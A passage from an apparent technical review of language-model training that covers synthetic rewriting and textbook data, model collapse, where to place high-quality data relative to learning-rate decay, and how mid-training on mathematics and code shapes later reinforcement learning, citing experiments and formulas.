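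*BeyondWeb* tests whether textbook generators help by passing on knowledge that the student model couldn't get from its own data. Replacing Cosmopedia with plain summaries of web pages lowered the student's average score only from 47.1% to 46.7%, compared with 45.5% for repeated web text. Most of Cosmopedia's benefit in that test could therefore come from packing information into fewer tokens. DatologyAI's own mixture of formats reached 50.4%. Niklaus and colleagues later found that the summary and continuation prompts from *BeyondWeb* did no better than DCLM, but *BeyondWeb* had used those prompts only as simple controls. DatologyAI did not release the data behind its best result, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

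Rewriting good source pages works slightly better than rewriting ordinary ones. In *BeyondWeb*, a mixture of good web pages and rewritten good pages scored 49.2%, and one with rewritten ordinary pages scored 48.6%. When the ordinary pages were not rewritten, the score was 45.6%. An earlier study, *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, also found that the gain from rewriting shrinks as the quality of the source rises.

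### How large the generator must be

Rewriting doesn't seem to need a large model. Niklaus and colleagues saw no consistent benefit above 1 billion weights with their mathematics prompt, where a 27-billion-weight generator led to a score of 14.76 and a 1-billion-weight generator to 15.31. In *BeyondWeb*, increasing the generator from 1 to 3 billion weights added 1.5 percentage points, and increasing it again to 8 billion added only 0.4. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found a higher threshold in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, where an 8-billion-weight generator beat a 3-billion-weight one, but a 70-billion-weight one was no better than the 8-billion-weight one and sometimes worse.

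Rewriting documents with a smaller model can take much less compute. REWIRE's developers used a 70-billion-weight model, which took about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-weight model, to make the 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 GPU-hours.

Mathematics is an exception to this pattern, and an important one for mid-training. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the student's score rose steadily with the size of the generator, from 10.6 with the smallest to 14.3 with the largest. The overall average stayed flat because reading scores fell. A developer who wants synthetic data for mathematics may therefore have good reason to use a larger generator. A larger generator probably also helps with textbooks written from a topic list, because it has to supply the facts itself. Difficult prompts also need a larger generator.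 REWIRE's expert rewrite prompt worked best with a generator of 4 billion weights.

### How much synthetic text to use

Kang and colleagues, a Meta-led team, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on unfiltered web text mixed with rewrites, question-answer text or synthetic textbooks. They measured loss on held-out English text from many sources. Models trained only on rewrites did no better than models trained only on web text. But in the larger runs, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as long to reach the same loss as with web text alone. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web text, and a mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

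The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, though this is approximate because the nearest tested shares were 20%, 33% and 50%. For textbooks, the best share in small runs was often below 5%.

Niklaus and colleagues found a much higher optimum share of synthetic text. Their average score rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, then stayed level up to 90%. The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. A model trained on too little ordinary prose has a higher loss on it, while practice with short questions and answers improves benchmark scores. The web text also differed, as Kang and colleagues used unfiltered pages, which leave more room for improvement.

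To estimate what would happen at larger scales, Kang and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\hat{L}(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimated $E$ than web text alone. On the other hand, their fits for model size suggest that larger models tolerate less of it, with 67% rewrites falling slightly behind 33%. They extended those curves to 400 billion weights from models no larger than 3 billion, so they are a weak guide to the largest systems.

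In direct tests by Niklaus and colleagues, table-style data beat FineWeb by 4.7 to 5.2 points at every model size from 0.5 to 6.2 billion weights, far more than the variation between random seeds. DatologyAI's mixture beat RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, by about 7 percentage points at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Part of that lead must come from better source pages. The mixture's lead over Nemotron-CC's best synthetic data was smaller, at 2 to 3.1 points.

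All these models started from random weights, whereas mid-training starts from a model that already predicts text well. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) does test mid-training. It reports that synthetic textbooks are better training data when organised as whole books, and that this held in two model settings. But the researchers trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary by chance.

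### Keeping the text varied

If a developer sends the same prompt to a model a million times, much of the output will be alike. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) describes the usual remedies, which are more varied seeds and prompts, and more random sampling. Combining 20,000 topics with ten audiences and five formats, for example, gives a million different prompts.

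Different prompts can still produce similar text. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) measured this with self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording the texts in a collection share. The score rose from about 0.1 to 0.3 as more samples were generated, because the same phrases and sentence patterns recurred. Near-duplicate removal catches texts that share much of their wording, but it misses lessons that have the same structure and different nouns. The student model may also learn to repeat the recurring phrases.

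Niklaus and colleagues compared the first ten characters of 10,000 word problems from each generator. Qwen 3 produced only 40 different openings, and 7,619 of its problems began the same way, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. But 23% of SmolLM2's mathematics output contained no digits, and only 57% of its equations were correct, against 79% for Qwen 3. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still did better, averaging 16.55 against 14.49 over four formats.

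They conclude that variety matters more than following the format, but their own figures are less clear-cut. Falcon 3's output had only 476 different openings, yet it produced the second-best students. Gemma 3's output was nearly as varied as SmolLM2's, but its students ranked next to last. SmolLM2 had also been fine-tuned on rewriting, which may account for some of its lead.

Variety may matter more in long runs. When DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the benefit of its varied mixture kept growing, while the benefits of Cosmopedia and of question-answer text levelled off. But Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens and filled 40% of the run, so it was repeated about fifteen times. Repetition could explain the levelling off just as well as uniform style.

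### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe what can go wrong when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. Suppose one web page in 1,000 mentions that fusarium turns tomato leaves yellow on one side. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 2,000 pages. On average two of them will mention the yellowing, but the chance that none do is

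$$(1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.135$$

or about 14%. If the next model trains only on those 2,000 pages, it has no way to recover the fact. Each generation loses a few more rare things, and none come back, so the text becomes narrower and more uniform.

The argument holds only if synthetic text replaces the real text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers have no reason to discard their old data, and that adding synthetic text to it avoids collapse. In the example, the original pages about yellow leaves would stay in the training set, however often the generator failed to reproduce them.

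Kang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a very small model trained on simple stories. Their own larger experiments found no such damage from rewritten pages. Synthetic textbooks did raise the loss, much as theories of collapse predict, but textbooks may also be poor preparation for predicting other kinds of prose. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation, so they could not observe whether damage builds up over several.

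Of the Phi models, phi-1.5 came close to the replacement condition because it trained on no human-written prose. Mid-training is much closer to accumulation. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture kept some ordinary text, and its roughly 58 billion synthetic tokens were about 1% of all the tokens the model had trained on by the end of that stage.

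## Why is the best data saved for late in training?

Most developers hold back good mathematics, code and question-answer text until near the end of training instead of mixing it into pretraining from the start. The usual reasons are that the model has less time to forget late data, that updates become less noisy as the learning rate falls, that good text is scarce, and that post-training may go better if the model has just trained on similar material. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and a falling learning rate can also reduce the benefit of late data.

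### Forgetting, noise and scarcity

Each update changes the weights a little, so later updates partly undo the effect of earlier ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this by taking a finished model and computing its loss on every batch of its own training text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{re}(t) = \mathcal{L}(B_t; \theta_T)$$

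Here $B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ is the final weights. The loss on early batches was close to the loss on unseen text, and the lowest losses were on batches from later in training. If the model retained all batches equally well, the curve would be flat. This favours placing the best data late, though the curve only measures how well a model retains particular passages. A model could predict an algebra page it trained on no better than an unseen one and still be able to do algebra.

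The argument about noise starts from the fact that one batch gives only a rough estimate of the direction that would lower the loss on all text. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, split each gradient into a useful signal $\bar{g}_t$ and random noise $\epsilon_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t(\bar{g}_t + \epsilon_t)$$

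Lowering the learning rate $\eta_t$ shrinks the random part of each step, so the weights settle and the loss drops. Mo and colleagues argue that a model can then absorb good text in finer detail. But lowering $\eta_t$ also shrinks the signal in each step, so the model learns less from each batch.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated text in the last 10% of training. One is a cosine schedule, and the other is warmup-stable-decay, which holds the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. Warmup-stable-decay with curated text scored best, at 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the curated text slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that a model needs time to adjust to new data, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too small for this. With only four runs,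 this explanation is still a guess.

A drop in loss at this stage can be misleading. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, describes a final phase with 30% high-quality data and a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. The loss dropped sharply, which the developers attribute to the high-quality text being easier to predict.

Developers concentrate good text because it is scarce, but they put it last for other reasons. If the Olmo team had spread its 100 billion mid-training tokens over all of training, those tokens would have made up about 1.8% of the text. Mo and colleagues add that after trillions of tokens a model learns little from another ordinary web page, so little is lost by replacing it. Waiting also makes mixtures easier to test. The Olmo team could test one by training an existing model on 100 billion tokens, whereas testing it from the start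 of pretraining would have taken trillions.

### A bridge to post-training

If mid-training prepares a model for post-training, it should move the model closer to the finished assistant. *ReMiT* compares the probabilities that models from different stages assign to the same text. The final RL model's probabilities were much closer to the mid-trained model's than to the pretrained model's. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the RL model started from the mid-trained model's weights.

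Liu and colleagues offer a more detailed account, in which mid-training is a bridge between general text and the fine-tuning data. Suppose fine-tuning takes $K$ steps from starting weights $\theta_0$. Let $J_P$ be the loss on general pretraining text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. Write $g_P^{(k)}$ and $g_T^{(k)}$ for the gradients of these two losses at step $k$. Forgetting, $\Delta_P = J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0)$, then has an upper bound:

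$$\Delta_P \le \underbrace{-\eta \sum_{k<K} g_P^{(k)} \cdot g_T^{(k)}}_{\text{gradient conflict}} + \underbrace{L_P\,\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{*}\bigr)}_{\text{effort}}$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If a step that improves the prediction of Python also improves the prediction of web text, the sum is positive and the bound falls, but if the step makes the prediction of web text worse, the bound rises.

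The effort term accounts for overshooting: even without any conflict, a long step can raise the general loss if that loss curves upwards, and $L_P$ limits how strongly it can curve. The length of the steps depends on the fine-tuning gradients. With a small enough learning rate, the sum of their squared norms cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the gap between the starting loss $J_T(\theta_0)$ and the lowest achievable loss $J_T^{*}$.

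Mid-training affects this formula only through the starting weights. If a model has already trained on code, its loss on Python starts lower, so fine-tuning has less to do and the effort term shrinks. This lowers the bound on the possible damage, but the actual damage may not fall. The derivation also assumes that both losses are smooth, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that this holds throughout a real language model.

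To predict which data would make a good bridge, they define the proximity advantage of a mid-training mixture $M$ for a fine-tuning dataset $T$:

$$PA(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(C4, T)$$

C4 is the filtered web corpus used for pretraining. The proximity score, $\text{prox}$, compares how often each token occurs in two collections. It combines three standard similarity measures, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A positive advantage means the mixture's token frequencies are closer to those of the fine-tuning data than C4's are. The score ignores word order, so shuffling every word in a textbook would hardly change it.

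### What the bridging experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens each. The control models trained only on C4. The others switched partway through to a mix of C4 and one of five other kinds of data: code, mathematics, FLAN instructions, general questions and answers, or better-filtered web text from DCLM. They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets, using five random seeds for each. The losses below are for the largest model after fine-tuning on Python code or on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

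| Added data | Share of mixture | Tokens before the switch | Python loss | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C4 only) | – | – | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| Code | 20% | 12.6 billion | 1.888 | 0.927 |
| Mathematics | 12% | about 42 billion | 2.175 | 0.851 |
| FLAN instructions | 5% | about 84 billion | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| Questions and answers | 20% | about 84 billion | 2.174 | 0.943 |
| DCLM web text | 20% | about 84 billion | 2.175 | 0.943 |

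These differences are easier to interpret as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Code data cut perplexity on Python from 8.8 to 6.6, or about 25%, and mathematics data cut perplexity on GSM8K by about 9%. These figures measure how well the models predict text. The experiment did not test how many programs worked or how many problems the models solved.

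Mismatched data had little effect and sometimes caused slight harm. Models trained on the code mixture had a loss of 1.873 on science questions, compared with 1.858 for the control. The effect on forgetting also varied. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the loss on web text was 3.018 with mathematics mid-training and 3.134 without it. After fine-tuning on Python, code mid-training lowered the web loss by only 0.005.

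Proximity advantage predicted the gains well, with a correlation of 0.87 in the 70-million-weight models, though the relationship was weaker in larger ones. The comparison between mixtures is not entirely fair, because the code mixture supplied about 23 billion tokens of code and the FLAN mixture only about 2 billion tokens of instructions. FLAN might have had a larger effect with more tokens.

The code data was also added after only a tenth of training, so the largest gain in the experiment came from data that was present for most of the run. This fits the idea of a bridge to fine-tuning, but it doesn't support saving code until the end.

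### Starting time and general text

Liu and colleagues then varied when they introduced the code and its share of the mixture, using models with 70 million and 160 million weights. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results on Python when they introduced the code early, but it did substantially worse than one with 10% code when they introduced it after 105 billion tokens.

Starting earlier also allows more code in total, which could explain part of the difference. But in another comparison, the later starts had more code. The researchers tried 10% code starting 42 billion tokens into training, 20% starting at 63 billion and 30% starting at 84 billion, which works out to about 9, 13 and 13 billion tokens of code. Python loss got worse with each later start, despite the larger share of code.

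They suggest that models have a "plasticity window", after which they adapt less easily to large amounts of new data. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which followed a cosine curve and had fallen to roughly a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. The models may have had too little time, at too low a rate, to recover from an abrupt change in their data.

Keeping some general text also worked better than switching fully to code. The 160-million-weight model had a Python loss of 2.134 with a mixture containing 20% code, 2.219 after a switch to pure code, and 2.314 with no added code. Its loss on web text was 5.079 with the mixture and 5.369 after the full switch. Continuing to train on general text, called replay data, makes the shift to code more gradual and lets the weights adapt without drifting as far from what web text requires.

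The mixture also had the advantage of starting earlier, though, at 12.6 billion tokens compared with 83 billion for the full switch. The model that made the full switch did worse despite training on about twice as much code, but it trained on that code at a lower learning rate. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of general text from the benefit of an earlier start.

### How decay can waste good data

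If the learning rate falls linearly from $\eta_0$ to zero over a phase of $T$ steps, the last tenth of the phase receives this share of the summed learning rate:

$$\frac{\int_{0.9T}^{T} \eta_0(1 - t/T)\,dt}{\int_{0}^{T} \eta_0(1 - t/T)\,dt} = \frac{0.005\,\eta_0 T}{0.5\,\eta_0 T} = 1\%$$

The first tenth receives 19%. If a developer puts the best documents last, those documents may barely change the weights. Shuffling the data within mid-training, as most developers do, avoids this problem because every source appears throughout the phase.

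Luo and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from worst to best by DCLM's quality score. Sorting clearly helped when the learning rate was constant. Most of the advantage disappeared when the learning rate decayed almost to zero, as it usually does in training, and the advantage shrank as the decay got longer or deeper.

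They found two remedies. One was to stop the decay at about a third of the peak learning rate. The other was to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last few saved models, which cancels some of the noise without making the updates smaller. Combining sorted data, a gentler decay and averaging raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% compared with randomly ordered data and normal decay. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model, built on a $5,090 budget, that was also trained on sorted data with a constant rate and averaging late in training.

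The summed learning rate is only a rough guide to influence, because the last updates have the advantage that nothing comes after them to undo them. Bergsma and colleagues combine the two effects. For AdamW, the most common training algorithm, the weight of update $i$ in the final model is

$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. A late update has a small $\eta_i$, while an early one loses influence through the long product. The best position is often somewhere in between.

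To check this, they trained ten models of 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens. Every model received the same 5 billion tokens from a code-rich mixture, but each in a different tenth of training. They repeated the test with three learning-rate schedules. Each time, the best tenth for the code mixture was the one where their retention curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped suddenly to 1% of its peak 70% of the way through training, the best position was before the drop. Under linear decay to zero, the curve turned up again just before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, favours linear decay to zero for pretraining in general but warns against putting the best data in the very last phase.

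Bergsma and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Meta's largest Llama 3 model did no better on GSM8K after annealing on the benchmark's training problems. Another possible reason is that such a large model had little left to learn from school mathematics.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests when to introduce good data and whether to mix it with web text. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion web tokens, then trained it on another 21 billion tokens that included the same amount of mathematics in every run. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for a final stage of only mathematics. When the learning rate was constant, saving the mathematics for that final stage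 gave the lowest loss.

Their mathematical model explains the reversal using the total learning rate applied to the specialised data:

$$R = \int_0^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is the share of mathematics in the batch at time $t$. With a constant learning rate, $R$ is the same wherever the mathematics goes. Late placement then wins because training on mathematics also reduces noise that has built up in the weights that matter for it. Under decay, moving the mathematics earlier increases $R$. Suppose mathematics makes up a tenth of the tokens in a phase that decays linearly to zero. As a pure final stage, it receives 1% of the summed learning rate. Mixed half and half with web text over the last fifth, it receives 2%, and spread evenly it receives 10%.

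This may explain why replay looked so useful in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used a decaying schedule. It also suggests that developers should not start lowering the learning rate before training reaches the good data. In all 19 of the 2026 study's tests of when to start the decay, the best schedule kept the rate high at first and lowered it only over the last 10–40% of the period containing the specialised data. OLMo 2's learning rate, by contrast, fell throughout mid-training. However, the 2026 researchers chose schedules by their loss on the specialised text and did not test the models after post-training.

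### Pretraining without decay

The learning-rate schedule that gives the best base model may not give the best assistant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights with several schedules, including one that held the learning rate constant after warmup. They then applied supervised fine-tuning to each model, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

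Without a mid-training stage, the 8-billion-weight model with no decay scored 0.8 points below the best decayed model before fine-tuning, but 1.1 points above the best decayed model afterward. The smaller model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead.

They also ran the full sequence with OLMo 2's mid-training data. The clearest comparison is between two 8-billion-weight models that both had a constant learning rate in pretraining. During mid-training, the rate fell to zero in one and stayed constant in the other. The model whose rate fell scored 2.1 points higher before fine-tuning but 2.5 points lower after it. Training without decay also gave better results after fine-tuning when the researchers trained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, both with and without another 500 billion tokens of mid-training.

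Yano and colleagues think the reason is that decay leaves the weights in a sharper valley of the loss. In a sharp valley, a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, so fine-tuning can more easily damage what the model has learned. They measured sharpness by adding up the loss's second derivatives over all the weights:

$$\text{Sharpness}(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

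The models trained with learning rate decay were two to three times sharper than those trained without it. Among the smaller models, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but this is based on only a handful of models. Some developers already use constant learning rates, as in the mid-training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

### From small models to frontier models

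The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and Liu and colleagues tested starting time and replay only up to 160 million. A narrow plasticity window could be a limitation of very small models. In the two-stage experiment, training without decay had a larger advantage at 8 billion weights than at 1 billion, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. The best schedule varied even among small models. In the 2026 scheduling study, the 630-million-weight model did best with decay over the last 40% of the mathematics period, while a 3-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, did best with decay over the last 20%.

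Differences in the data may matter as much as size. Liu and colleagues pretrained only on web text, so their models had a lot to learn before they could predict Python well. Current developers usually include plenty of code and mathematics in pretraining, so mid-training should have less to add. Liu and colleagues also used fine-tuning sets of fewer than 14,000 examples each, while leading models now go through long periods of reinforcement learning (RL). Neither they nor Yano and colleagues tested RL, so it is unknown whether it would preserve, enlarge or erase the differences they found. They also didn't test when to introduce documents about how an AI should behave.

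## What does mid-training on technical text achieve?

Developers include technical text in mid-training to build particular abilities. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wanted the model to improve at mathematics, code and recalling facts to answer questions, and to start learning to follow instructions and reason at length. When mid-training includes long-context extension, developers also want the model to handle long documents.

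Mid-training on technical text produces its largest measured gains in mathematics and code. Some of the benefit appears only during later reinforcement learning (RL), which often fails on hard problems when the model has had too little of this mid-training.

### Gains and losses by skill

The table gives scores for two open models, Olmo 3 and Granite-3.3-8B, before and after mid-training. The Olmo 3 figures are averages over groups of tests. IBM released Granite-3.3-8B in 2025. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained its finished base model on about 27 billion more tokens of mathematics, code, science, chat and general web text.

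| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Code | 19.8 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Questions with written answers | 68.5 | 71.3 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 74.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.2 | 20.0 |
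| Granite-3.3-8B | MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 23.8 | 29.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | MMLU (exam questions) | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 80.4 | 74.9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.2 | 47.0 |

None of Olmo 3's averages fell during mid-training, but the long-context stage that followed erased some of the gains, lowering the mathematics average to 54.4 and the code average to 30.6.

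Granite lost about five points on each of three tests. Its average on a standard set of six general tests fell from 68.1 to 64.9 when GSM8K is excluded. With GSM8K included, the average barely changed, from 66.2 to 66.5, and Runwal and colleagues describe Granite's general performance as preserved. The losses were about the same when the researchers left out the code and science data, so neither caused them.

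Scientific reasoning depended more on the mixture. When the researchers added only mathematics, Granite's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so both scores may reflect how the model formatted its answers more than what it knew. When the mixture included science data, the Granite and Nemotron-H models gained 6 to 13 points on this test.

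These runs used sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Runwal and colleagues warn that so much training on short text can weaken a model's ability to handle long documents, and that developers often need a short extra stage to restore it. But in the one model on which they tested the timing, mid-training worked best after long-context extension. That model, with 3 billion weights, solved 23.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with about 10% when mid-training came earlier. This may be because the model was already stronger at the later starting point.

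### A correct answer to start from

RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. In RL for reasoning, the model usually makes several attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. If mid-training raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to about 81%. In a batch of 128 such problems, the model would then produce a correct answer to about 104, up from about 19. The benchmark score rises by only nine points, but RL has more than five times as many problems to learn from.

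Problems can also be too easy. GRPO, a widely used RL method, compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem. If the model generates 16 answers and all are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A problem it solves 99% of the time is therefore about as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same RL to two base models with 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Qwen improved on a wide range of mathematics tests, and its answers grew steadily longer. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to give a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

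The researchers then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages before repeating the RL. The choice of collection made only a small difference to the model before RL but a large one afterward. RL brought clear gains after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but only marginal gains after FineMath-4plus, where the repetition also returned. Using more text helped too. A model mid-trained on 100 billion tokens did better after RL than one mid-trained on 70 billion, although the two had scored about the same before it.

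Their final recipe used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then 20 billion at a falling rate. For the second part they made three versions, one trained on short worked solutions, one on long ones and one on both. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 30.5% to 56.0% in the first part and to between 56% and 64% in the second. The version trained on long solutions had the lowest average on the main mathematics tests, at 23.5%, against 25.5% and 27.3% for the others. After RL it was the best of the three and roughly matched Qwen, so the base-model scores were misleading here too.

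Long solutions also made RL less stable. Answers suddenly grew much longer and scores dropped. The researchers reduced the problem by using a more detailed prompt and gradually raising the length limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

Runwal and colleagues found the same dependence in a wider set of seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. For most of them, RL alone left AIME scores near zero. Mid-training followed by RL raised the average score on six math, code and science tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Adding science to the mid-training data changed that average by 3 to 6 points, whereas altering the RL data changed it by less than 2.

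Some models had more to gain from mid-training than others. IBM Research reports that Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.6% of MATH500, a set of competition math problems, before mid-training, 43.1% after it, and 64.6% after RL. Nemotron-H-8B started at 66.6%, fell to 61.6% after mid-training, and reached 83.0% after RL. Without an RL-only score for Nemotron-H on this test, it is unclear whether mid-training contributed to the final result.

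### Can later training make up for a weak start?

If reasoning data is useful mainly as preparation, a developer might be able to skip it and do more fine-tuning instead. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this at NVIDIA in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, using models with 8 billion weights, each pretrained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The control model had no added reasoning data. For three others, reasoning examples made up 20% of the tokens throughout pretraining and came from a large, varied set, a small set with long, careful solutions, or both.

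Right after pretraining, the control averaged 52.7 on general, mathematics, science and code tests, and the model with both sets averaged 64.1. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. With twice as much fine-tuning data, the control reached 34.0 on a harder group of tests, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early reasoning data. After RL, the control averaged 37.9 and the model with both sets 56.7. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 12.3% and 45.2%.

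Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot replace early training on reasoning data, but the models they compared did not train on equal amounts of it. The models with early reasoning data had trained on 200 billion tokens of it, while another 4.8 million fine-tuning examples would total less than 160 billion tokens even if each filled the 32,000-token limit. The experiment shows that doubling the usual amount of fine-tuning isn't enough, but a much larger increase might be. It also had no separate mid-training stage, so it supports introducing reasoning data before post-training but doesn't show that late in pretraining is the best time.

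Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared mid-training and RL under a fixed compute budget. They used very small models, with 100 million weights, and artificial word problems about settings such as zoos and schools. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was right. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then divided the budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They treated each RL problem, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, as equivalent to about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

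Mid-training with little or no RL worked best on new problems of the same difficulty as those in training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which none of the training covered, some mid-training followed by RL with most of the compute worked better. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. Mid-training gave the model complete solutions to imitate, while RL let it try longer combinations of steps it had already learned.

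### New skills or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. The usual test compares pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 is. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@128 of about 72% on that problem. If RL raises a model's average pass@1 across a benchmark to 80% but hardly changes its average pass@128, the training has mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

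Zhang and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found this pattern in mathematics and code and concluded that RL stays within the limits of the base model. Other studies found that RL produced new abilities, mostly on artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered. Zhang and colleagues argue that both findings can be right. In their experiments, RL on problems like those in pretraining raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on such problems. When they trained on problems just beyond that range, pass@128 also rose by up to 42% on harder problems. Training on problems that were far too easy or far too hard helped much less.

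RL still depended on the model having seen basic examples in pretraining. In another test, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data made up of the simplest problems from a second setting. At 0% or 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the model's skill to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

Runwal and colleagues side more with the view that RL extends ability. During RL, their mid-trained Granite model gradually solved problems that it could not solve at the start. But a problem can look unsolvable because the model has had too few attempts. A model would fail all 16 of its attempts on about 85% of the problems that it has a 1% chance of solving on each attempt. Their measurements of the weights suggest a narrower role for RL, because mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights and RL only about 5%. RL also changed the weights in much the same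 places with or without prior mid-training, although it worked well only after mid-training.

*ReMiT* uses the differences between a base model and its RL-trained version to improve mid-training itself. The two gave similar probabilities to most tokens, but the RL model was much more confident at a small number of them, including "Therefore", "Adding" and "boxed", a command that marks a final answer. The researchers then gave such tokens more weight in the mid-training loss:

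$$w_t = \operatorname{clip}\bigl(2\,\sigma(\hat{L}_\Delta(x_t)),\; 1-\epsilon,\; 1+\epsilon\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{L}_\Delta(x_t)$ is the base model's loss on the token minus the RL model's loss, after subtracting the average difference for the passage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ limits how far a weight can move from 1. For example, if the average difference is zero, a token with probability 0.6 under the RL model and 0.2 under the base model has a weight of 1.5 before clipping.

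This method raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 3% across several model families, and by 5.2% for an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. More than 2% of an advantage remained after post-training. Ordinary next-token prediction can therefore provide some of the gains a model gets from RL, but a developer first needs an RL-trained model to supply the weights.

Although their conclusions appear to differ, the studies agree that RL can make rare successes common and combine familiar steps into longer solutions. None found that RL added basic skills that earlier training had left out.

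### Textbooks, worked steps and question format

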